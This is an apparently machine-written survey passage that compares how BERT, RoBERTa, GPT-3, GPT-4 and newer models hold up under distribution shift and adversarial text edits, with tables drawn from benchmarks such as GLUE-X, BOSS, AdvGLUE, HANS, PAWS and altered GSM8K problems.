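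| Inference | MNLI | Telephone calls; letters; face-to-face conversations |

The simplest of the thirteen models was a bag of words, which ignores word order. Seven others combined word vectors (word2vec or GloVe) by averaging or with an LSTM, a convolutional network or a reading-comprehension system. The remaining five were transformers: BERT base, BERT large, RoBERTa large, DistilBERT and ALBERT, a variant of BERT that reuses parameters in several layers.

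The table shows scores on the training source and then on the new one. For sentence similarity, the score is the correlation between the model's ratings and people's, multiplied by 100.

| Training source → new source | LSTM (word2vec) | BERT base | BERT large | RoBERTa large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions → video captions | 75.7 → 38.3 | 91.8 → 89.5 | 92.8 → 90.5 | 94.2 → 94.3 |
| Headlines → news sentences | 66.2 → −1.9 | 87.0 → 69.9 | 88.3 → 63.6 | 91.3 → 75.5 |
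| SST-2 → IMDb | 87.5 → 78.0 | 91.9 → 87.5 | 93.6 → 88.3 | 95.6 → 92.8 |
| IMDb → SST-2 | 89.9 → 63.7 | 91.8 → 87.6 | 92.9 → 88.6 | 94.3 → 91.0 |
| CNN → *Daily Mail* | not tested | 53.2 → 46.7 | 67.2 → 59.8 | 71.5 → 72.2 |
| Telephone → letters | not tested | 81.4 → 82.3 | 84.0 → 85.1 | 89.6 → 90.0 |
| Telephone → face-to-face | not tested | 81.4 → 80.8 | 84.0 → 83.2 | 89.6 → 89.4 |

The paper's best-known comparison is in the first row, where the LSTM lost 37 points, about half its score, and RoBERTa gained 0.1. That comparison overstates RoBERTa's robustness, since RoBERTa lost 15.8 points between headlines and other news sentences. BERT base scored similarly on the three MNLI genres (81.4%, 82.3% and 80.8%), but the change between them is mild because only the premises come from different genres. Crowdworkers wrote all the hypotheses.

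Small changes of source affected all the models about equally. Across the twelve pairs of Yelp cuisines, BERT base, BERT large and RoBERTa each lost 0.8 to 0.9 points on average, and a convolutional network with GloVe vectors lost 0.7. On Amazon reviews, BERT base transferred well between men's, women's and baby clothing but poorly from baby clothing to music.

### Model size and RoBERTa's advantage

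Hendrycks and colleagues found that larger versions of BERT and ALBERT did not have smaller gaps between in-distribution and out-of-distribution performance, and that RoBERTa was more robust than BERT large.

The gaps partly reflect differences in test difficulty. BERT base lost 6.5 points going from CNN to the *Daily Mail* but gained 3.6 going the other way, so the CNN questions were probably easier. A fairer comparison uses one test set and measures how much worse a model does when it has trained on the other source. Across the eight such comparisons in the sentence-similarity, ReCoRD and film-review results, training on the other source lowered scores by an average of 5.4 points for BERT base, 7.1 for BERT large and 3.6 for RoBERTa.

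Both conclusions hold under this check. BERT large lost at least as much as BERT base in seven of the eight comparisons, although the news sentences account for much of the difference in the averages. RoBERTa lost less than BERT large in all eight. BERT large still scored higher than BERT base on the new source in six of the eight cases.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tested whether models can detect text unlike their training data. They gave sentiment classifiers unrelated text, such as newsgroup posts, and flagged any text that a classifier labelled with low confidence. With the threshold set to catch 95% of the unrelated text, the bag-of-words model wrongly flagged 88% of ordinary reviews, BERT large 31% and RoBERTa 43%. RoBERTa's higher accuracy therefore didn't come with better detection at this threshold, though BERT large and RoBERTa scored almost the same on a measure that covers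 all thresholds.

The amount of pre-training text can't by itself explain why transformers did better than older models, because GloVe's vectors were trained on about 840 billion tokens and BERT on about 3 billion.

### How well standard accuracy predicts OOD accuracy

RoBERTa's smaller losses may be no more than its higher standard accuracy predicts, in which case it has no extra effective robustness.

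The prediction can be very good. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) made four new test sets for SQuAD by repeating the original procedure with passages from Wikipedia, the *New York Times*, Reddit and Amazon reviews. They matched the lengths of the passages and gave crowdworkers nearly the same instructions, so little changed except the source. They then ran more than 100 models from the SQuAD leaderboard. For a human baseline, they answered about 1,000 questions from each set themselves, after practising on 500 others.

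| New test set | Average loss, all models (F1) | Loss, BERT large | Loss, people | Slope of trend | $R^2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| *New York Times* | 3.8 | 2.1 | 0.1 | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 14.0 | 11.5 | 2.9 | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 17.4 | 11.9 | 3.0 | 1.36 | 0.89 |

$R^2$ is the share of the variation in the new scores that a linear fit on the old scores explains. A slope of 1.36 means that each extra point on SQuAD comes with 1.36 extra points on Amazon reviews. Better models therefore have smaller gaps even when they lie exactly on the trend, so a small gap is not evidence of special robustness.

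Models with similar SQuAD scores can still differ on the new sets. Two versions of XLNet scored 95.1 and 94.9 on SQuAD but 81.7 and 85.7 on Amazon reviews. The trend also doesn't explain why models lose so much more than people. Miller and colleagues checked whether the new sets had different types of answer, sentence structure or reasoning. On Reddit, the change in answer types predicted a loss of 2 to 3 points, but the actual average loss was 14.

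On film reviews, the comparison between BERT and RoBERTa depends on how the loss of accuracy is measured. Moving between SST-2 and IMDb lowered accuracy in log-odds, the scale on which Taori and colleagues fitted their trend, by 0.46–0.48 for BERT base, 0.49–0.52 for RoBERTa and 0.52–0.66 for BERT large. If ordinary models all lose about the same amount on this scale, RoBERTa did no better than BERT base, and its smaller gap in percentage points came from its higher starting accuracy. But three models are too few to establish the trend.

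The same dataset also shows that models with similar standard accuracy can differ in robustness. An LSTM with GloVe vectors scored 91.3% on IMDb, just below BERT base's 91.8%, but only 79.9% on SST-2, against 87.6% for BERT. This is good evidence that pre-training made BERT more robust than its standard accuracy alone would suggest, at least on film reviews.

### More than 350 question-answering models

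Awadalla and colleagues ran a much larger search for models that beat the trend. Their models ranged from 11 million to 175 billion parameters and included BERT, RoBERTa, T5, GPT-2 and OPT, Meta's 2022 counterpart to GPT-3. They used SQuAD as the standard test and averaged F1 over 15 other datasets, including Miller and colleagues' four and others on school science questions, film plots and medical articles.

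Fully fine-tuned models followed the same trend between SQuAD scores and scores on new questions, whatever their architecture. These models included BERT and RoBERTa, which suggests that RoBERTa's advantage on new questions is about what its SQuAD score would predict. Size was not strongly related to effective robustness among fine-tuned versions of BERT or of GPT-2. Two training methods designed to improve robustness made no noticeable difference.

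Models that answered from a prompt, with or without examples, were well above the trend, though they didn't necessarily give more right answers. The best fine-tuned model and the best model prompted with examples had similar scores on the 15 new datasets, but the fine-tuned one scored more than 10 points higher on SQuAD. Fine-tuning seems to teach a model things that help only on SQuAD. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples for GPT models from 16 to 1,024, SQuAD scores rose and effective robustness fell.

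The single trend is an average over very different datasets. On DROP, which requires arithmetic and other reasoning over a passage, fine-tuned models improved quickly only after they passed about 70 F1 on SQuAD. On SearchQA, whose passages come from web searches, better SQuAD scores brought smaller gains than on other datasets, and most prompted models had no advantage. Awadalla and colleagues fine-tuned most models only once, although repeated runs of RoBERTa large gave similar results.

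### GLUE-X: new sources for eight tasks

Later benchmarks covered more tasks than the 2020 studies. *GLUE-X* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained models on eight GLUE tasks and tested them on 15 datasets from other sources.

| Model | GLUE | GLUE-X | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 82.1 | 64.1 | 21.9% |
| BERT large | 83.3 | 65.8 | 21.0% |
| RoBERTa base | 85.3 | 68.7 | 19.4% |
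| RoBERTa large | 87.8 | 71.6 | 18.5% |
| T5 small | 80.4 | 65.4 | 18.6% |
| ELECTRA large | 89.2 | 74.6 | 16.3% |
| People | 87.1 | 80.1 | 8.0% |

The large versions of BERT and RoBERTa each had a relative drop about one point smaller than the base version. Switching from BERT to RoBERTa at the same size changed the relative drop by about 2.5 points. T5 small, with 61 million parameters, had a smaller relative drop than BERT large, with 335 million. Yang and colleagues conclude that architecture may matter more than size, but BERT and RoBERTa have nearly the same architecture, so much of the difference between those two must come from training.

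The averages depend heavily on one task, judging whether a sentence is acceptable English. BERT base's score on this task fell from 59.8 to 17.7 when the test sentences came from school exam questions, which accounts for nearly 30% of its average loss across the eight tasks. Its sentiment score fell only from 92.9% to 89.4%. On most tasks, models with higher standard scores also did better on new sources, but on MRPC, a small paraphrase dataset, they tended to do worse.

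### BOSS: choosing harder changes

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argued that earlier benchmarks were too easy. SST-2 and IMDb both consist of film reviews and, by an automatic measure, are one of the most similar pairs of sentiment datasets. A T5 model trained on Amazon reviews even scored higher on IMDb (92.7%) than on Amazon (90.9%). The criticism is fair for pre-trained models, though Hendrycks and colleagues' LSTM dropped 26 points when transferred in one direction between SST-2 and IMDb.

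Their own benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one large training dataset and three test sets from different sources. They preferred candidate datasets on which a fine-tuned model did worst, so the drops are large. T5 fell from 90.9% on Amazon reviews to 49.9% on tweets, and from 93.1 F1 on SQuAD to 37.5 on SearchQA. But BOSS doesn't measure ordinary changes of source, because choosing datasets by a model's failures is a milder form of adversarial filtering, and four of the 15 test sets, including ANLI, contain examples that people or programs made to fool a model.

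Yuan and colleagues varied model size, training time, the number of training examples and the number of adjustable parameters, and compared standard accuracy with OOD accuracy. The relation took several forms:

- **A straight line.** This was the most common result, and it held for all the sentiment tests. The slope was below 1, so the gap widened as standard accuracy rose, unlike on Reddit and Amazon in Miller and colleagues' study.
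- **A line that steepens.** In question answering, OOD scores rose slowly at first and then much faster.
- **A V shape.** In inference, OOD accuracy first fell and then rose. Yuan and colleagues suggest that models learn shortcuts such as word overlap before they learn the task. In their example, however, ANLI accuracy stayed between about 28% and 38%, never far from chance.

Both benchmarks also include text-davinci-003, a later OpenAI model in the GPT-3 line. On GLUE-X it scored 65.0, about the same as BERT large, but its gap was 11.5 points, compared with 17.5 for BERT. It is unclear what counts as a new source for such a model, since its pre-training corpus may contain the test sets. *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (2026) instead measures how the prompts of real users change after a model is deployed.

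Recent models can still be sensitive to simple changes. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), rewording the sentence templates lowered accuracy on one simple task from 98% to 71%, and adding typos lowered it on another from 96% to 80%. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, changing the symbols for the answer options lowered accuracy from 65% to 60%.

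### Whether the same models withstand edits

Models that cope well with new sources don't necessarily cope as well with edited text. Miller and colleagues also tested their SQuAD models on Jia and Liang's distracting sentences. Standard scores predicted these results less well than results on the natural changes, with an $R^2$ of 0.73 for AddSent against 0.89 or more. AddSent's search for the most harmful sentence explains only part of this difference, because $R^2$ was still only 0.79 for AddOneSent, which involves no search.

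In BOSS, as models improved at detecting toxic comments on a news-comment platform, they got worse on AdvCivil, a set of adversarially edited comments from the same source. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to a growing reliance on shortcuts, but the models may simply have called fewer comments toxic. One prompted model, T0, scored 10.6% on the original comments and 80.9% on the edited ones, while LLaMA scored 89.7% and 20.2%. These scores suggest that most of the original comments are harmless and most of the edited ones are toxic, so calling fewer comments toxic could raise a model's score on the first set and lower it on the second.

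ELECTRA large had the highest score and the smallest relative drop of the 19 fine-tuned models on GLUE-X, but it fell behind RoBERTa on AdvGLUE because of two inference tasks. After training on MNLI, ELECTRA scored 76.9% on inference examples from new sources, and RoBERTa scored 77.3%. ELECTRA's accuracy on these examples did not predict its below-chance scores on AdvGLUE's edited MNLI examples.

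Studies of newer models also find no stable relation between adversarial and out-of-distribution robustness. In *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models*, Yang, Tab and colleagues (2024) found no clear correlation for Llama 2 7B, a negative correlation for Llama 2 13B and a positive one for Mixtral. They had only a few results per model, so the differences may be noise.

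Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, made a more careful test. They fine-tuned several sizes of OPT and OLMo 2 on 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and measured accuracy on seven other datasets throughout training. At each point $t$, they subtracted the accuracy on dataset $d$ that the standard score predicted:

$$e_t^{d} = s_t^{d} - f^{d}(s_t^{\text{std}}).$$

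They then checked whether these remainders rose and fell together across datasets. For some pairs they did, and for others one rose as the other fell. The same pair could do either depending on the model, and the pattern was no clearer in larger models.

The largest models they trained on SNLI illustrate the problem. Each dataset has two possible answers here, so guessing would give 50%.

| Model | SNLI (standard) | MNLI (new sources) | HANS | PAWS |
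|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion parameters | 96.1 | 86.0 | 58.8 | 49.7 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion | 98.0 | 84.1 | 66.7 | 69.6 |

OPT did about as well as OLMo 2 on MNLI. On PAWS, OLMo 2 scored almost 70%, while OPT did no better than guessing. Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test sets during pre-training, which might have helped OLMo 2. Even so, OPT's results show that a model can handle new sources well and still fail when two sentences share their words but differ in meaning.

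## Prompted GPT-3 against fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa

*Prompting GPT-3 to Be Reliable* (Si, Gan et al., 2022) compares a prompted GPT-3 model with fine-tuned BERT and RoBERTa on several of the tests described so far. GPT-3 lost less accuracy than the fine-tuned models on every test, and it also got more of the altered examples right on all but HANS. But the models differ in size, pre-training and method of adaptation, so the comparison can't separate the effects of these factors. The GPT-3 model tested was also a 2022 successor to the original.

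### Design and results

Si and colleagues built each prompt from randomly chosen examples of the ordinary training data. They used 16 examples from MNLI for HANS, 16 from QQP for PAWS, and 16 clean examples of the task in each prompt for AdvGLUE and the contrast sets. For MRQA, a reading-comprehension benchmark with six datasets for training and six from other sources for testing, they used eight examples.

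They ran GPT-3 themselves and took the fine-tuned models' scores from earlier work. The HANS and PAWS figures are Tu and colleagues' averages for the large models, and the contrast-set figures come from Gardner and colleagues. Each cell below gives the score on the standard test and then on the altered one.

| Altered test | BERT | RoBERTa | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HANS | 86.2 → 71.4 | 89.1 → 77.1 | 77.6 → 75.3 |
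| PAWS | 91.3 → 40.1 | 89.0 → 39.5 | 83.5 → 73.7 |
| AdvGLUE | – | 91.7 → 51.7 | 84.2 → 69.3 |
| Contrast set, BoolQ | – | 86.1 → 71.1 | 85.5 → 80.0 |
| Contrast set, IMDb | 93.8 → 84.2 | – | 94.1 → 93.6 |
| MRQA, new sources (F1) | – | 81.6 → 62.1 | 79.8 → 77.2 |

GPT-3's advantage over the fine-tuned models is clearest on the contrast sets, because its accuracy is about the same as theirs on the original examples and drops less on the edited ones. On IMDb, it matched the human score of 93.9% on edited reviews. Si and colleagues did not report consistency (how often a model gets both reviews in a pair right), but GPT-3's scores on the original and edited IMDb reviews imply a consistency of at least 87.7%, compared with 77.8% for BERT.

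GPT-3 has the smallest gap between MNLI and HANS accuracy, but RoBERTa is more accurate on both. GPT-3 scored 1.8 points lower than RoBERTa on HANS, and its gap is smaller only because it scored 11.5 points lower on MNLI. GPT-3 does have high effective robustness, since Tu and colleagues' BERT base scored higher on MNLI (84.5%) but only 62.5% on HANS.

### The HANS and PAWS scores in detail

GPT-3's average on HANS combines very different results. The table below compares its scores with the average of 100 BERT base models fine-tuned on MNLI and with RoBERTa large fine-tuned on SNLI, both from earlier sections.

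| HANS category | GPT-3, entailment | GPT-3, non-entailment | BERT base, non-entailment | RoBERTa large, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | 87.9 | 96.9 | 28 | 88.4 |
| Subsequence | 84.0 | 53.7 | 5 | 28.2 |
| Constituent | 87.2 | 42.2 | 13 | 21.7 |

GPT-3 shows no sign of the broadest shortcut, since it is more accurate on non-entailments than on entailments when the hypothesis merely reuses the premise's words. On the other two categories it still leans towards "entailment", by 30 and 45 points, and on constituents it does worse than guessing when the shortcut gives the wrong answer. Si and colleagues suspect that this bias comes from pre-training, in which case skipping fine-tuning doesn't remove every shortcut.

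The PAWS result is the hardest to interpret, though it looks the most impressive. About 69% of the PAWS-QQP pairs are not paraphrases, so GPT-3's 73.7% is only about 5 points better than always answering "no". Part of its 34-point lead over BERT and RoBERTa could come from answering "paraphrase" less often, and Si and colleagues report no ranking measure that would rule this out.

### AdvGLUE and the choice of adversary

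Wang and colleagues selected AdvGLUE's automatic edits to fool BERT and RoBERTa, so DeBERTa is a fairer comparison for GPT-3. Si and colleagues give DeBERTa's scores in an appendix.

| Task | RoBERTa large | DeBERTa large | GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (sentiment) | 96.0 → 58.5 | 96.3 → 57.9 | 96.1 → 78.4 |
| MNLI (inference) | 89.8 → 45.2 | 90.9 → 55.5 | 78.1 → 56.4 |
| RTE (inference) | 86.6 → 45.4 | 90.2 → 78.9 | 83.4 → 87.7 |
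| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 94.1 → 52.5 | 94.9 → 57.9 | 79.8 → 57.4 |
| QQP (duplicate questions) | 92.0 → 57.1 | 92.3 → 60.4 | 83.5 → 66.7 |
| Average | 91.7 → 51.7 | 92.9 → 62.1 | 84.2 → 69.3 |

On the edited examples, GPT-3 leads RoBERTa by 17.6 points and DeBERTa by 7.2. Selection doesn't explain all of that difference, since DeBERTa is also a somewhat better model than RoBERTa. On MNLI and QNLI, GPT-3 and DeBERTa are within a point of each other. GPT-3 still drops about half as much as DeBERTa from the original to the edited examples (14.9 points against 30.8), partly because it starts nearly 9 points lower.

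RTE alone accounts for almost half of GPT-3's lead over RoBERTa. GPT-3 scored 4 points higher on the edited RTE examples than on the originals, probably by chance, since the sample is small. AdvGLUE has a hidden test set of 4,978 examples and a much smaller public development set. GPT-3's scores seem to come from the public set, because its 87.7% on RTE equals 71 correct answers out of the 81 public examples, and no whole number of correct answers out of the 304 hidden ones gives that percentage. The scores for RoBERTa and DeBERTa come from the hidden set.

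This mismatch shouldn't bias the comparison much, because Wang and colleagues divided the examples at random, but it does make GPT-3's scores less precise. Most tasks have 78 to 148 public examples, so each task score has a standard error of about 3 to 5 points, and the average has a standard error of about 2 points.

The size of the RoBERTa baseline is also unclear. Si and colleagues' caption lists 123 million parameters, the size of the base version. For AdvGLUE this must be a mistake, since the scores match those Wang and colleagues published for RoBERTa large. (The average is 51.7 here and 50.2 in the original because Si and colleagues left out an F1 score for QQP.) The label may be right for MRQA, in which case GPT-3 was compared with a weaker baseline there. T5 fine-tuned on SQuAD alone scored 69.7 on the new MRQA sources, so GPT-3's lead over the best fine-tuned models there is about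 7.5 points, half of its lead over RoBERTa.

### A later model than GPT-3

Si and colleagues use "GPT-3" to mean code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model also known as Codex or GPT-3.5, unless they state otherwise. They chose it because it was the most accurate on most of the datasets they tried. An appendix table shows how much this choice matters.

| Model | Examples in the prompt | QQP | PAWS |
|---|---|---|---|
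| code-davinci-002 | 4 | 78.2 | 80.5 |
| code-davinci-002 | 16 | 83.5 | 73.7 |
| text-davinci-001 (175 billion parameters) | 16 | 72.4 | 42.4 |
| text-curie-001 (6.7 billion) | 16 | 40.1 | 32.1 |
| BERT large, fine-tuned | – | 91.3 | 40.1 |

text-davinci-001 is an earlier model of the same size as the largest GPT-3. It scored only 2 points higher on PAWS than a fine-tuned BERT, which has about one five-hundredth as many parameters, and it did much worse on ordinary questions. So neither 175 billion parameters nor prompting was enough to do well on PAWS. Whatever helped code-davinci-002 must lie in its later training, which OpenAI has not described in enough detail to identify the cause. The PAWS result is therefore poor evidence about the GPT-3 of 2020, which would probably have scored closer to text-davinci-001.

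text-curie-001's 32.1% is about what a model would score by calling every pair a paraphrase, so its small gap of 8 points is no sign of robustness.

The first two rows also show that the PAWS score is sensitive to the prompt. Going from 4 to 16 examples raised accuracy on QQP by 5 points but lowered it on PAWS by 7. The extra examples may have taught the model something about QQP that fails on PAWS, or they may have made it more likely to answer "paraphrase". Si and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary across random choices of examples, so some of the change may be due to chance.

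### What prompting contributes

A prompted model's parameters never adjust to the quirks of MNLI or QQP, which could explain its robustness. Testing this requires adapting the same model in two ways, as *Looking at the Overlooked* and an earlier study of prompting did with BERT and RoBERTa.

*Looking at the Overlooked* (2022) first gave BERT a fill-in-the-blank prompt without fine-tuning, and then fine-tuned it on small samples of K examples from MNLI.

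| | MNLI | HANS, entailment | HANS, non-entailment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 42.0 | 57.5 | 53.1 |
| K = 16 | 45.6 | 73.2 | 34.4 |
| K = 32 | 46.9 | 98.3 | 3.3 |
| K = 128 | 52.7 | 99.9 | 0.1 |
| K = 512 | 61.4 | 100 | 0.1 |

BERT had almost no bias towards "entailment" before fine-tuning, and it adopted the shortcut completely after a few dozen examples. Its size and pre-training corpus stayed the same, so fine-tuning must have caused the change. But the first row is weak evidence that prompting makes a model robust, because BERT was close to guessing on HANS, and a model that guesses has no bias to measure.

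RoBERTa gives better evidence of how fine-tuning affects robustness. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning* (2021), a prompted RoBERTa large did better on HANS than on ordinary inference examples before any fine-tuning. As the fine-tuning sample grew, its accuracy on ordinary examples rose quickly, while its median accuracy on the lexical-overlap non-entailments fell below 10%. Small samples contain few or no counterexamples to the shortcut of treating word overlap as entailment. MNLI has a few hundred, and fine-tuning on all of it restores much of the lost accuracy, as Tu and colleagues' HANS scores show. Fine-tuning therefore reduces accuracy on these non-entailments most when the sample is large enough to teach the shortcut but has too few counterexamples to correct it.

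On MRQA, Si and colleagues prompted GPT-3 once with examples from the training sources and once with examples from each new source, and it scored 77.2 both times. They suggest that the examples mainly specify the task, in which case their source matters little. The source can matter more for a fine-tuned model, because its training examples change its parameters.

Leaving the parameters unchanged doesn't always help, though. The MRQA results include T5 adapted to SQuAD by ordinary fine-tuning and prompt tuning, which freezes the model and trains only a short string of vectors placed before the input. Both versions scored about 95 on SQuAD. On the six new sources, prompt tuning averaged 71.7 and fine-tuning 69.7, but the whole advantage came from one dataset of textbook questions (66.8 against 54.3), and the two methods averaged nearly the same on the other five.

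Prompts can also introduce shortcuts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *DecodingTrust*, wrote prompts in which every worked example paired a misleading cue with a particular answer. Some of these cues misled GPT-3.5, and GPT-4 was less susceptible. Du and colleagues describe related faults in earlier GPT-3 models, which favoured the most frequent answer in the prompt, answers in certain positions, and words common in the pre-training corpus.

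### Test answers in the pre-training text

HANS and PAWS had been online since 2019, and AdvGLUE was made by editing GLUE development examples that were public even earlier. The edits leave the correct answers unchanged, so a model that had memorised the original answers would have an advantage. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of ChatGPT*, decided against testing ChatGPT on GLUE-X because ChatGPT's training data might include all of GLUE.

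GPT-3's scores don't appear to come from memorised answers. A model that had memorised the HANS labels would not score 42% on the constituent non-entailments, and one that had memorised the MNLI and QQP labels should not trail BERT by 8 to 9 points. Partial exposure could still have raised some scores by a few points. It is least plausible as an explanation for GPT-3's smaller gaps between standard and adversarial scores, because memorising the standard examples would widen those gaps.

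### A check against larger fine-tuned models

If size were the main reason for GPT-3's success, larger fine-tuned models should match its performance. *Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* reports the best score on each test among 19 fine-tuned models of up to 13 billion parameters, counting only those that scored at least 85% on the standard test.

| Altered test | Best fine-tuned model | GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) |
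|---|---|---|
| PAWS-QQP | 50.9 | 73.7 |
| Contrast set, BoolQ | 79.3 | 80.0 |
| Contrast set, IMDb | 95.7 | 93.6 |
| HANS, lexical overlap | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| HANS, subsequence | 70.3 | 68.9 |
| HANS, constituent | 71.2 | 64.7 |

A good fine-tuned model matches or beats prompted GPT-3 on every dataset except PAWS. GPT-3's advantage on contrast sets in Si and colleagues' table therefore comes more from the old baselines than from prompting. On PAWS, no fine-tuned model came near GPT-3's score, which suggests that training on QQP creates a bias that adding parameters doesn't remove.

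Some differences in setup favour the fine-tuned models, and others favour GPT-3. The fine-tuned column reports the best of many models separately for each test, which raises its scores. But those models were trained for three epochs, and Tu and colleagues found that longer training helps on rare counterexamples. GPT-3 is also more than ten times as large as any of them, so the PAWS comparison can't rule out an effect of size beyond 13 billion parameters. The rate of "paraphrase" answers may also account for part of the PAWS difference.

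### ChatGPT and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE

*On the Robustness of ChatGPT* tested newer models on AdvGLUE's public examples in February 2023, using prompts with an instruction and no worked examples. Its "attack success rate" appears to be an error rate, because random guessing scores 50% on two-answer tasks and 66.7% on three-answer tasks. The table below converts it to accuracy.

| Model | SST-2 | QQP | MNLI | QNLI | RTE | Average |
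|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLOOM (176 billion parameters) | 51.3 | 41.0 | 26.4 | 50.0 | 43.2 | 42.4 |
| text-davinci-002 | 54.0 | 71.8 | 45.4 | 54.7 | 64.2 | 58.0 |
| text-davinci-003 | 55.4 | 44.9 | 55.4 | 61.5 | 65.4 | 56.5 |
| ChatGPT | 60.1 | 82.0 | 67.8 | 65.5 | 75.3 | 70.1 |

BLOOM, an open multilingual model about as large as GPT-3, did no better than guessing. Its scores on all five tasks are identical to those of GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, most likely because both models gave the same answer to every question in a task. BLOOM's size did not help here because it had not learned to follow the instruction. A prompted model can fail these tests just by misunderstanding the task, which rarely happens with a fine-tuned model.

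ChatGPT scored highest of the ten models on every task, but its average was less than a point above the 69.3% that code-davinci-002 reached on the same examples with 16 worked examples in the prompt. Two successive text-davinci models differed by 27 points on QQP, which suggests that these figures are imprecise. There are only 78 QQP examples, and the researchers tried only one wording of the instruction. They also did not report scores on the original examples, so it is unknown how far each model's score fell.

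As a partial check on memorisation, they used two datasets that first appeared in 2022. On product reviews from the Indian shop Flipkart, ChatGPT and DeBERTa large both had an F1 score of 60.6. On choosing a diagnosis from a patient's answers, ChatGPT scored 20.2 and DeBERTa 4.5, where guessing would give 4. ChatGPT therefore kept its advantage on new data in the hard task but not in the easy one, though the diagnosis result rests on only 100 cases.

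*DecodingTrust* gives more reliable numbers. It tests the March 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on AdvGLUE's test set and also reports scores on the matching unedited examples and on new edits made against newer models.

| Model | Original examples | AdvGLUE | Edits made against Alpaca | Against Vicuna | Against StableVicuna |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best fine-tuned model on the AdvGLUE leaderboard | 92.7 | 65.8 | – | – | – |
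| GPT-3.5 | 79.1 | 67.4 | 49.2 | 50.4 | 59.7 |
| GPT-4 | 87.6 | 78.2 | 55.6 | 59.0 | 63.3 |

GPT-3.5 matched the best fine-tuned model on AdvGLUE even though it scored 13 points lower on the original examples. GPT-4 scored 12 points higher than the fine-tuned model on the edited examples, and its accuracy on duplicate questions didn't fall. Warning the models in the prompt that the text might contain typos or misleading synonyms changed little. GPT-4's average stayed at 78% and GPT-3.5's dropped by 3 points.

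GPT-4's error rate depended on the kind of edit. It got 9% of the examples with typos wrong, 25% of those with TextFooler's word swaps and 37% of those with a distracting phrase such as "and true is true". RoBERTa's gains over BERT were also largest on typos. In one review, replacing "experienced" with "skilled" was enough to change GPT-4's answer.

### New edits made against newer models

The last three columns come from AdvGLUE++, for which Wang, Chen and colleagues ran five word-level attacks on Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna. These are open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters that, like GPT-4, were trained to predict the next token and then to follow instructions. GPT-4 lost 9 points on AdvGLUE but between 24 and 32 on AdvGLUE++. This supports the suspicion that AdvGLUE was fairly easy for the GPT models because its attacks targeted BERT and RoBERTa.

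The comparison between AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ isn't proof, because the two sets also differ in quality. AdvGLUE's word edits had to pass a vote of five annotators, and *DecodingTrust* describes no such check for AdvGLUE++. The scores on duplicate questions suggest that AdvGLUE++ needed one. On the edits made against Alpaca, GPT-4 scored 23.1% and GPT-3.5 scored 24.6%, where guessing would give 50%. GPT-4 does much better than GPT-3.5 on the unedited questions, so their similar scores here suggest that many of the official answers may be wrong. Swapping a word in one of two duplicate questions can easily make them different questions. On MNLI, however, GPT-4 beat GPT-3.5 by 12 points on the Alpaca edits, as expected if most of the labels there are correct.

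The AdvGLUE++ results do not include BERT or RoBERTa, so it is unknown whether they would beat GPT-4 on edits designed to fool models related to it, as BERT beat RoBERTa on the later rounds of ANLI. *Decomposed Trust* (2025) still uses the sentiment, duplicate-question and inference examples from AdvGLUE++ to measure whether compressing a language model makes it less robust.

### Altered mathematics problems

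Since about 2024, much of the work on edited test sets has moved from sentiment and inference to mathematics, where answers are easier to check. The usual starting point is GSM8K, a collection of school-level word problems. GSM-Symbolic turns 100 of them into templates, so a program can change the names and numbers, or add a clause, and work out the new answer. Early results resembled those for BERT. Adding one clause cut some models' accuracy by up to 65%. In another study, reordering the statements in a problem cut accuracy by more than 30%.

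Stronger models are now much less affected by edits to these problems. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) applied several kinds of edit at several strengths to the same 100 problems. Irrelevant sentences caused a collapse only in GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, which also failed when the problem was embedded in a long text. The stronger models were robust to most changes of wording and format. For harder problems, *An Investigation of Robustness of LLMs in Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) cites a 2026 study that made 13 kinds of textual edit to problems from AIME, an American competition for school students, and found the leading models largely resilient.

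Other results are less reassuring. Every model that *MathRobust-LV* (2025) tested scored lower on GSM-Symbolic's variants than on GSM8K. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) found that most models, including commercial ones, lost accuracy on both GSM8K and the 2025 AIME problems, roughly in proportion to the amount of material added. Additions with numbers lowered accuracy more than additions without them. Models can mistake an irrelevant number for part of the problem, much as they could mistake Jia and Liang's added sentences for an answer.

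The most dramatic recent drops in accuracy are on single problems. The *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026), a competition about how models solve olympiad problems, lists one problem on which rephrasing lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy from 100% to 60%, and another on which experts' changes lowered the accuracy of GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, from 70% to 20%. The organisers picked these examples to show that such failures exist, so the figures describe a worst case, as accuracy after an attack does.

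Edits that change the right response remain much harder than edits that preserve it. *GSM-Plus-BN* (2026) tested open models on altered problems in Bangla. GPT-OSS-120B scored 89.8% on reworded problems, and the best models scored over 85% when only the numbers changed. On the "critical thinking" edits, no model scored above 31.8%, and one scored 6.6%. In GSM-Plus, the English collection on which GSM-Plus-BN is modelled, these edits delete information needed to solve the problem, so the right response is to notice that it has no answer. Contrast sets exposed the same mistake in BERT and RoBERTa, which often kept their original answer after an edit had made it wrong.

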